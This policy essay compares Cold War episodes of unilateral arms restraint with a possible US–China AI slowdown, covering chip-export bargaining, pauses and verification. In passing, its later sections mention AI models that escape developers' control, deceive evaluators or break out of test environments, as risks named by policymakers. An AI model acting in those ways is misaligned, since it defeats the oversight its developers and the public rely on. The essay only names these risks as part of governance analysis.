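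The timing suggests that Truman's decision prompted the Soviet one, but it can't prove that Moscow would otherwise have held back. Sakharov thought Moscow would have gone ahead anyway. *Andrei Sakharov*, an EncycloSearch encyclopedia article, quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and exploited it either way. He was a young physicist then, not one of the officials who made the decision, but he knew the system from the inside. The Soviet Union also had a promising design and a working atomic bomb to set it off, so the project would have been tempting whatever Washington did.

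York asks how much the United States would have risked if it had held back and the Soviet Union had not. In reality, the United States tested a hydrogen device equal to 10 million tons of TNT in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested the layer cake, equal to about 400,000 tons, in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb of the American type in November 1955. York assumes the layer cake test would still have taken place on the same date. In his scenario, the United States would have detected it, recognised that fusion had produced part of the energy, and started a crash programme with better computers than it had in 1950. He thinks that programme would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956.

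In what York calls the worst plausible case, the Soviet hydrogen bomb would still have come in November 1955, leaving the United States somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind. He argues that such a gap wouldn't have mattered, because a country typically needed several years to get from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton atomic bomb it tested in 1952, which would have been enough for the few targets that needed one so large. York thinks it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, since there would have been no American test to show that a better design existed.

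Goncharov's history supports York on that last point. Soviet scientists had searched for a two-stage design since 1952 without finding a convincing one. When they heard how powerful the American Bravo test of March 1954 was, they concluded that an efficient design must exist and that it couldn't be either of the types they had been pursuing. By the end of April they had worked out the principle of using radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. The American success helped them by showing what was possible and which approaches to drop, as leading AI research does for followers now. Without Bravo the Soviet discovery would probably have come later, but nobody can say how much later, because the search had already begun.

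York also hoped a delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, because he considered both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He put the chance of a deal on the hydrogen bomb at much less than even, but thought the benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

### The test moratorium, 1958–61

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from open-air nuclear tests had frightened people around the world. A later study cited by the National Security Archive at George Washington University suggests that the fallout caused about 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States alone. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while their diplomats tried to agree on a permanent ban. No treaty required the moratorium, so any of the three could resume testing at any time.

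Each side could easily see whether the other was testing in the air, but small underground explosions were harder to detect. An American panel, the Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958), had studied this problem before the halt began. Its work included a paper by the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe on hiding underground tests. The talks then stalled for years over how to verify a ban.

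The halt lasted nearly three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly broke it with a long series of tests, including two in October that American officials estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. After a personal appeal to Khrushchev failed, Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing on 5 September. The following year the United States resumed large tests over the Pacific. Because a series on the Soviet scale takes months to prepare, the Soviet government must have been getting ready while its diplomats were still discussing a ban.

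Military need doesn't fully explain when the Soviet Union resumed testing. An American intelligence assessment made during the moratorium, published in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, judged that more tests would help the Soviet Union improve its weapons but that it had no overriding need for them. The political situation had changed more, as East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall on 13 August, less than three weeks before the first test. Kennedy had also been considering whether to resume testing, so the Soviet Union may have ended a moratorium that was already in doubt.

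*Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, classes the testing moratorium as a partial success that later failed. Three rival governments stopped testing for almost three years on informal promises. When the Soviet Union cheated, the others knew at once, but it still gained months in which it was ready to hold large tests and the United States was not. The Americans could have reduced that advantage by keeping their test sites and crews ready.

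### Kennedy's offer, 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, a condition anyone could check. On 5 August, the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space (National Security Archive, 2013).

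The speech was only part of the reason for the treaty, because the governments had been negotiating for five years and already knew where they disagreed. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Both superpowers had just finished large test series and had less to gain from another one soon. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war. Fallout also landed on the countries that caused it, so each government had its own reason to stop.

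The treaty did not slow the arms race much. The National Security Archive (2003) argues that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The Soviet Union had matched an American concession that required little of either country, and the more valuable kind of testing continued underground.

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged dozens of other gestures that summer, mostly of psychological rather than military importance, but the exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode and called it the Kennedy experiment, attributed the slowdown partly to the experiment's success. The administration thought public hopes for further agreements were getting out of hand, West Germany objected more and more strongly, and an election year was coming. Restraint can therefore end because it unsettles a leader's allies and voters, even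 if the rival responds well.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories to other uses, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspections.

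The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave neither side a way to check the other. The Soviet Union signed it and began to expand its own programme enormously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants, which worked under the cover of bodies such as the health ministry, the agriculture ministry and a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat. The programme lasted into the 1990s.

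The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a rival exploiting restraint, though bad faith may not fully explain it. The programme dated from the 1920s, and its supporters didn't need an American example to want a better one. Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* dates the decision behind the new programme to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet leaders may not have believed then that the Americans had stopped their own weapons work.

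American intelligence had encouraged that doubt by passing Moscow false information that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme. They think that, at a minimum, Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was making one, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

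It is hard to tell how much that belief mattered compared with other motives. Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, states that Moscow had since 1949 been falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons. A government that invents such charges may come to half-believe them, or may simply find them useful. Either way, the American restraint was real, but Soviet leaders could not confirm it, because it is easier to show a rival that stocks have been destroyed than that no secret laboratory exists.

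The United States lost less than the size of the Soviet programme suggests, because it could still use nuclear weapons to retaliate against a biological attack. But the programme created other dangers, including the risk that its materials and expertise would spread after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw many of its short-range nuclear weapons, on land and at sea, without waiting for a treaty. He had telephoned Mikhail Gorbachev beforehand. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Gorbachev's first reaction as somewhat cautious but positive.

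Gorbachev called Bush back on 5 October, eight days after the announcement, with cuts that matched and in some respects exceeded the American ones, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). He promised to go down to 5,000 long-range warheads, instead of the 6,000 that the START treaty allowed, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. According to an American intelligence paper reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, some of the 503 were already out of service, so part of the Soviet response was not new. Bush and his Russian counterpart made a second round of cuts in early 1992.

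Both sides took these steps without signing anything or agreeing to inspections. They could move fast partly because both had wanted something similar for some time. The National Security Archive notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. NATO had called for talks on short-range weapons in Europe to begin that autumn, and Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s.

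The failed coup against Gorbachev in August made action urgent. For a day or so it looked as if hardliners might take over, and American officials realised they were unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* argues that Bush acted partly to help Gorbachev bring his weapons under firmer control. The two leaders were by then closer to partners than rivals, so the case is a limited guide to states that still fear each other.

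### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for reducing tension between rivals who don't trust each other. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and a Macmillan psychology textbook introduces it as an alternative to war or surrender. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, says what it will do and when, and invites the other to respond. It then carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing in return.

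The first steps are small enough that the side taking them could withstand it if the rival exploited them, and that side always keeps the ability to retaliate. The rival must be able to verify each step. If the rival responds well, the next step is larger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds firmly to that act alone and keeps the offer open.

Osgood's method suits the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the AI race. Each time a state keeps a promise, it gives its rival some evidence that it will keep the next one, without giving up much. The method works much less well in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival would accept the small concessions and keep racing.

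Kennedy's 1963 offer fits Osgood's theory best, because Kennedy announced it publicly, limited the first step, set a visible condition and got a quick response. But the process stopped well short of where Osgood wanted such exchanges to lead. Bush's initiative had most of the same features but began with a very large cut, which was less risky than it looked because Gorbachev had already asked for similar cuts.

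The nuclear test moratorium began with a complete halt, which left no further step to offer as a reward. Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme was public and left the United States able to retaliate, but the Soviet Union couldn't confirm that the programme had ended, and the Americans couldn't check the Soviet response. In 1949, 13 years before Osgood published his theory, Fermi and Rabi proposed something close to its first step. The United States would announce that it would not build the hydrogen bomb, invite other countries to make the same pledge, and keep its atomic bombs in reserve, but Truman never tried this.

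### What separates answered restraint from exploited restraint

| Case | Who held back, and on what terms | Could the rival see it? | What the rival did, and how soon | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Nobody; advisers proposed an American renunciation, and Truman refused | A test would have been visible, design work would not | Moved from studies to a decision to build within four weeks of Truman's announcement | Soviet spies, an existing design, a recent atomic bomb |
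| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain, by informal promises | Yes in the air, less so underground | Soviet Union kept to it for almost three years, then resumed without warning | Berlin crisis, military pressure, American debate about resuming |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | United States, as long as others did the same | Yes | Treaty signed in eight weeks | Five years of talks, Cuban crisis, fallout, freedom to test underground |
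| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States, unconditionally | Only in part | Signed a ban within three years and secretly expanded its programme | Old Soviet programme, American disinformation, no inspections |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | United States, with an invitation to respond | Announcements yes, withdrawals only in part | Matching cuts in eight days | Failed coup, earlier Soviet proposals, fear of losing control |

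In both cases where US restraint drew a quick, favourable answer, the rival already wanted a deal. Gorbachev had been proposing cuts like those of 1991 for years, and in 1963 both superpowers had been trying to find an acceptable test ban since 1958. In 1969, by contrast, Moscow did not want to give up biological weapons, and it took two years even to accept the idea of a treaty. The rival's prior interest in a deal is probably the most important condition for a favourable answer, but it also makes the role of restraint harder to judge, because the unilateral step may only have brought an agreement forward.

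Nobody can see what a rival wants, and people tend to infer it afterwards from the outcome. There were warning signs in 1971, when the American and Soviet governments agreed to drop inspections from the biological weapons treaty. Gorbachev's record before 1991 was encouraging, since he had argued for cuts at times when they were to his disadvantage. A rival's past proposals, and the checks it is willing to accept, are therefore better evidence of its intentions than its reply to the latest offer.

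Cheating lasted longer when it was harder to detect. The Soviet Union could break the nuclear test moratorium whenever it wanted, but when it did, the whole world knew the same day, and Kennedy ordered new tests within four days. Its secret biological weapons programme expanded for roughly two decades. A state that holds back should therefore worry less about whether its rival might cheat than about how much the rival could gain before anyone noticed.

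The United States had a secure reserve of nuclear weapons in all five cases, so the reserve can't be why the Soviet Union reciprocated some acts of restraint and exploited others. It did allow American presidents to take the risk of holding back. Even the largest violation, which involved biological weapons, did not leave the United States defenceless.

When a step is easy to reverse, the side that holds back loses less, as the United States did when it returned to underground nuclear testing in 1961. But either side can easily leave such a moratorium. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was harder to reverse, since the army had destroyed its stocks and given up its factories. That made it more convincing to anyone who could see what had happened, but more damaging if it turned out to be a mistake.

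Five cases are too few to separate these conditions from one another, and all five involve the same two countries. Each also drew historians' attention because of something like a treaty or a scandal. Rivals may have ignored many quieter acts of restraint, or matched them without anyone announcing it.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked for a wider range of examples. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarises his finding that developers and governments delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. In a longer version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, he adds that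 he isn't yet claiming restraint over AI is justified, only that people should explore it alongside other approaches.

The long list of unbuilt technologies shows that people sometimes hold back, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when one of two close rivals does. Some of the technologies may simply have been impractical. Electric cars, for example, may have lost to petrol cars a century ago because batteries were poor, and dropping a technology because it doesn't work yet isn't restraint. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of restraint because the scientists who wanted to hold back thought they could probably build it.

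The first difference between the Cold War cases and AI is who decides. Truman could start or stop American work on the hydrogen bomb with an order, because the government owned the laboratories. Private investors own the AI companies, so a president who promised China an American slowdown would need a law or the companies' agreement to keep the promise. The companies can also hold back without the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but neither company can commit the other. Beijing would have to judge the behaviour of several competing companies as well as the US government.

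AI work is also easier to hide. Oppenheimer's committee wrote that nobody could be confident a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, so a test would warn the world before any country could rely on the weapon. An AI company can measure a new model's capabilities privately. Forbidden biological weapons work was similarly easy to hide, because it used ordinary laboratories and looked from outside like medical research. Large data centres are harder to conceal than laboratories, which gives inspectors a place to start, but they would still need to find out what the chips were doing.

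In 1949, the advisers knew of no non-military use for the hydrogen bomb, and no company lost customers when a government stopped testing. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, earn billions from their products and raise more from investors. A slowdown would also delay uses that people want, such as new medicines. These potential losses give governments and companies a strong reason to look for agreements that leave most of the AI business alone.

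Under the 1963 treaty, governments gave up the nuclear tests that everyone could see and continued testing underground. An agreement to delay only the public release of AI models would be similar, and it might attract a rival because the rival could keep developing models in private. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, and a release delay could likewise reduce misuse by the public.

York's argument that losing first place mattered little applies only partly to AI. He thought a few months didn't matter because a country took years to turn one successful prototype into a stockpile. A company that finishes training a model can immediately run many copies of it on chips it already has, so being first could bring an advantage much sooner. But York's other reason, that production capacity mattered more than the date of the first test, is close to Parrack's argument about the American lead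 in chips.

The United States would also have a less certain fallback if it slowed AI development. Presidents could risk being wrong about Soviet intentions because American nuclear weapons would still work. Those weapons still protect the country against a China that is ahead in AI, unless AI makes it possible to disable them. The Cold War cases offer little reassurance to anyone who expects an AI system to produce such a breakthrough. They are more reassuring if AI spreads gradually through the economy, because a country that fell behind would have time to notice and respond.

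In one way, rivals have more reason to respond to restraint over AI than over most weapons. A model that escaped its developers' control would endanger the developers too. A hydrogen bomb mainly threatened the enemy, but fallout harmed the people who ran the tests, and that shared harm helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty. But scientists could measure fallout in soil and milk and explain to both governments what it did to the body. Estimates of the danger from AI still rest largely on judgement, so Chinese and American leaders may not agree that they face the same danger.

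Chinese officials also have to believe that a slowdown is real. The commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay with the kind of hostility that Sakharov would have expected from Stalin's government. An American slowdown would give Chinese officials good reason to be suspicious if it exempted secret military projects, or if American officials described it at home as a way to stay ahead. Rumours of hidden laboratories would do the same, whether or not they were true. The United States itself spread such rumours about its biological weapons work.

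## Trading a lead in computing power for an agreement

Chinese officials would have more reason to accept an American slowdown if it came with something they wanted. The United States could offer access to its chips, which Chinese companies want, and its models, which they learn from. A lead in computing power can therefore give the leader both time for some delay and something to trade. But the leader can't sell chips without shortening its lead, and it has less to bargain with if it refuses to sell them.

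### What each side can offer or threaten

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. In negotiations, Washington can loosen or tighten that access, offer to share safety methods or restrain its own AI development, or threaten to keep racing. Some of these offers would be easier to take back than others.

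| American offer | What China would gain | Can Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to rent chips abroad | Compute within weeks | Yes, by withdrawing licences |
| Finished chips | Years of use | No, it can only stop later deliveries |
| Advanced memory or chipmaking machines | A better chip industry of its own | Hardly, although machines need parts and servicing |
| Safety methods | Fewer accidents | No, but the United States benefits too |
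| Slower American development | Less risk of falling far behind | Yes, but the lost months stay lost |

American restraint is hard to use as a bargaining chip. ChinaTalk argues that the United States can slow down safely without an agreement. If so, it may do so anyway, and China has no reason to offer anything in return. A president also has to be able to deliver the slowdown. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe the steps required. American companies would have to agree on what counts as a paced rate of development and how to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination, bind any company that refused to join, and only after that extend the arrangement abroad. Leicht warns that a single major company outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before.

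China has leverage of its own, mainly because it processes most of the rare earths, metals that American industry needs for magnets and electronics. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, expects each country to try to depend less on the other, the United States by finding other suppliers of rare earths and China by replacing American technology. So both governments' leverage shrinks over time, and neither knows whose will shrink faster.

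### What a freeze would do for each side

Different kinds of freeze would affect the country that is behind very differently. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States. If both countries stop improving their models, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both continue at half speed, China needs 14 months to reach today's American level, so the lead doubles when measured in months. If both may advance only to today's American level, China catches up after seven months. The United States would then have lost its lead in models, but with about nine times China's compute it could still run many more copies of them.

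Chinese leaders could reasonably refuse the first two arrangements even if they thought AI was dangerous. Suppose they value catching up at 1, permanent second place at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. They think a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if none occurs, gives them a 20% chance of catching up, while a freeze carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40 to them, and a freeze only 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.29. American leaders who agreed about the odds, and who valued staying ahead at 1 and losing the lead at 0.3, would put racing at 0.77 and a freeze at 0.98. A freeze would reduce the risk for both countries, but it would also secure the American lead and end China's chance of catching up.

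The table shows what could change China's choice.

| Assumption | Value of racing to China | Value of a freeze to China | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 | 0.29 | Race |
| Tighter chip controls cut the chance of catching up to 2% | 0.28 | 0.29 | Freeze, barely |
| China puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40% | 0.26 | 0.29 | Freeze |
| Better terms raise the value of second place under the deal to 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Freeze |
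| The better terms are chips, which double China's chance of catching up if it breaks the deal | 0.52 | 0.44 | Race |

The numbers are invented, but they distinguish three ways to win China over: threats, shared evidence of danger, and benefits offered in return. They also show why offering chips is risky, because chips make the deal more attractive but increase the appeal of breaking it even more.

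The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* makes a similar argument for why China might not agree now. China seems to be narrowing the gap in models and is adding power stations much faster than the United States, so an agreement now would limit it just as its advantages become clearer. That reasoning depends on the forecast that China's position will improve. The average gap on Epoch AI's index has barely moved since 2023, and if tighter chip controls widened it, China would get better terms by settling early.

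The history of arms control adds to the suspicion. In QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Beall had offered arms control as a model of how rivals can survive together, but his counterpart saw a rival that had signed agreements and then collapsed.

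### How Beijing responded to the calls for pacing

Amodei's September essay called for both talks with China and tighter chip controls. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, according to Qi.

Chinese state media focused on the chips and on who had written the rules. China Daily wrote that the proposal sounded like "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the China Daily article also said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed their planned safety dialogue.

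Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that weekend in a journal of China's internet regulator. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian news report, he accused some countries of using national security as a pretext for denying others advanced technology. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish report, adds that he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats. His article appeared a day after Amodei's essay, so he probably wrote it before the essay came out. It is therefore better evidence of how Chinese security officials already saw American AI than of what they thought of pacing.

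Some Chinese researchers share the hostility. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. He also fears that Anthropic could permanently control the most advanced AI, and he sees cheap, open models as the way to prevent it. Amodei has much the same worry about a Chinese lead. Readers on Chinese technology sites mostly agreed with Liu.

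*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, blames Amodei's wording. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, thinks it unrealistic to call a government "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study showing that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. But the study measured ordinary people, not leaders, and Beijing objected to the chip controls as well as the language, so politer wording alone would probably not have changed its answer.

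Beijing may still take the dangers seriously. A national standards committee has published an AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have a continuing right to watch a model during development, but they have no such right in China. The rules therefore do little about models that a company keeps for itself.

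China has also proposed its own institutions. It promotes shared responsibility and AI that is "always under human control". The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, was founded there on 29 July 2026, and The Brussels Times interprets it as a way to extend the contest beyond China's borders. Beijing has more say in such a body than in a scheme drawn up by three American companies. An offer to negotiate there, or in a forum the two countries designed together, would not require Washington to give up any chips and would address China Daily's complaint about who was invited.

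Singer thinks the refusal reflects current relations and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is the case in the table where China's estimate of the danger rises, and it is the only change that requires neither threats nor incentives.

### Widening the lead first

In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei says he wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Export controls would stay in place during talks with China. The best argument for this strategy is that American companies could still use the lead to slow down a little even if the talks fail. Anthropic adds that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. It cites forecasts that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which suggests that waiting would strengthen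 the American position.

Anthropic hopes to secure that lead by 2028, but in September 2026 Amodei feared a disastrous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, so by his own dates the danger could come first. But he says that his steps need not happen in order, so some pacing could begin now within the present lead.

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might negotiate, but it might also hurry, steal more or prepare to attack. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a very hostile follower that expects to lose is the one that gambles on technology it doesn't understand.

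In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling China's progress unless it accepts a deal that binds both sides. Amodei's plan treats the controls as a standing policy, but a threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Washington would therefore have to say in advance which restrictions it would lift or not impose if China signed.

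### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project favors the reverse order, in which the United States pauses early to show China that it is serious. Lifland names the group's Plan A and the draft ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as possible agreements. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development slowly and try to slow China down.

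A pause persuades a rival only if a government that secretly meant to race would be unlikely to try it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington is sincere, and expects a sincere government to pause 80% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. After a pause, Beijing should raise its estimate to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If pausing gives up so little that an insincere government would do it 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 25%. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's game, each side had to be more than 50% sure of the other before it held back, so only the first pause would be enough there. Postponing one training run by six weeks while research continues is close to the second kind. Tightening chip controls at the same time also makes a pause less persuasive, because a government that planned to win would like that combination.

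A pause that shrinks the American lead gives China a reason to negotiate slowly. If the pause delays Chinese companies a quarter as much as American ones, each month of it takes about three weeks off the lead. A six-month pause for talks would cut a nine-month lead to four and a half months, and Chinese negotiators could expect better terms by waiting longer. The United States could limit this incentive by announcing at the start a date on which the pause would end if the talks had made no progress. It would also have to be willing to resume development, which would be politically difficult if the pause had become popular or the evidence of danger had grown.

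Leicht opposes a pause outright, and subtitled a 31 March essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics". By September he was describing how the industry might implement pacing, a milder measure, and he put international agreement last on his list of steps. The AI Futures Project puts an agreement close to the start because it doesn't believe a purely American slowdown can last long enough.

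### Selling chips for inspection, or refusing to slow

A third strategy would relax some export controls if China let inspectors verify a shared limit on AI development. It has the clearest appeal to Beijing, which has asked for looser controls, and it would let the United States see what Chinese companies are doing, which a slowdown most needs. Renting compute to China would be the safest concession, because Washington could cut off access the day an inspector was turned away. China would prefer the concessions that are hardest to reverse. It has sought looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which would help it end its dependence on the United States.

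President Trump and Speaker Johnson oppose any slowdown. Their best argument is that a promise Washington can't check is worthless, while every month of restraint loses ground to China. A president who clearly intends to race also gives China a reason to want talks. But that pressure works only if he would stop in return for something, because China gains nothing by offering to slow down if the United States will race regardless. At the September summit Trump wanted AI "exactly where it is", so he wasn't offering American restraint.

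### What chip sales have bought so far

The US government has already tried selling chips to China, though not in exchange for restraint. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences indefinitely for Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later it granted licences. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the aim as keeping China dependent on American technology, and doubts that this can work with a government intent on self-reliance. According to Transformer, by August Beijing was reportedly also pressing for looser export controls on memory chips, and the Commerce Department had reportedly frozen new technology restrictions to please Beijing.

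In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell China the much stronger H200. A CFR briefing put its performance at six times that of the best chip then available to China and nine times the export-control limit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found little logic in the timing, because Trump had won a trade truce from Xi Jinping in October without offering chips, then agreed to sell them six weeks later, apparently for nothing in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) interprets the decision as a sign of Beijing's leverage, since fear of disrupted trade had begun to shape American policy.

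In return for allowing the chip sales, the administration asked for money. A rule issued in January 2026 set a 25% tariff on the chips and required each one to pass through American territory for testing. According to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, which cites Reuters, the Commerce Department had by May cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or at most about 750,000 in all, but none had shipped. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes this kind of policy as auctioning access to the highest bidder.

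Beijing then told Chinese companies to hold off buying the chips. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, says that American and Chinese requirements blocked the sales and that changes in Washington partly prompted China's shift, though it couldn't establish which changes. The American rules required buyers to show adequate security procedures and to keep the chips out of military use. Some local governments in China also subsidised data centres that switched to domestic chips.

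Chinese companies evidently value these chips more than the Chinese government does. Anthropic quotes a Chinese executive who called the effect of American chip supply "huge, really huge", and Chinese companies have smuggled and rented what they couldn't buy. The government was willing to do without 750,000 H200s to protect its own chip industry. CNAS (2025) had predicted something like this, arguing that China would not stay dependent on American chips. A negotiator who offered finished chips in exchange for inspections would be dealing with the government, so judging the offer by the companies' demand would overstate its value. Still, Beijing turned down a commercial sale with conditions attached, and it might treat the same chips differently as part of a wider settlement.

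The November 2026 rule on rented compute gave Washington a new bargaining chip of the more useful kind, because officials could grant licences in return for concessions and stop granting them if China broke its word. If the government presents the rule as permanent protection, it gives up the chance to bargain with it.

### Why neither side can believe the other's promises

A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a deal but each expects the other to have a reason to break it later. Here the balance of power keeps shifting while they bargain. If the US lead is shrinking, the United States wants a deal soon but fears that a rival who signs while behind will walk away after catching up. If the lead is growing, the United States has a reason to wait for better terms, and the rival fears that the deal will bind it but not a much stronger United States. Officials on each side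 tend to believe that time favours them, and when both do, neither makes its best offer.

A chip sale makes this worse because the two sides perform at different times. The chips arrive once and work for years, while China has to keep up its restraint month after month. Delivering the chips in small batches helps, as long as each batch is worth less to China than staying in the agreement. If 750,000 chips were split into ten equal deliveries, China could gain at most 75,000 by cheating straight after one arrived. Small batches don't solve the problem for memory technology or chipmaking machines, because a few deliveries may teach Chinese engineers what they need.

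China has equal reason to doubt the United States. Washington restricted the H20, released it, approved the H200 and then restricted rented chips, all within 20 months. A Chinese leader who gave up a self-reliance policy for American supplies would risk losing them in another reversal. Congress or a later president could also undo whatever Trump promised. And because Washington can't say how large a lead would be enough, as Qian found, Beijing can't tell whether the United States plans to trade its lead for restraint one day or keep it forever.

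The leader can make its promise more believable by naming in advance the lead at which it will start to slow, and letting outsiders measure it. It can also make an initial concession on something other than chips, such as admitting Chinese scientists to some safety evaluations. Neither step helps China build stronger models, but the first would carry some weight because it would constrain an American government that wanted to race.

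### From Lima to the September summit

The United States and China have reached agreement on AI when it did not require either to give up its position in the race. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither country had planned to hand that decision to a machine, so the agreement did not restrain either of them.

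Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Beall, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that two dangers needed the leaders' attention, the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic framework. In the same month, NCAFP reported that Trump was holding back new export controls and delaying shows of support for Taiwan to keep relations with China stable.

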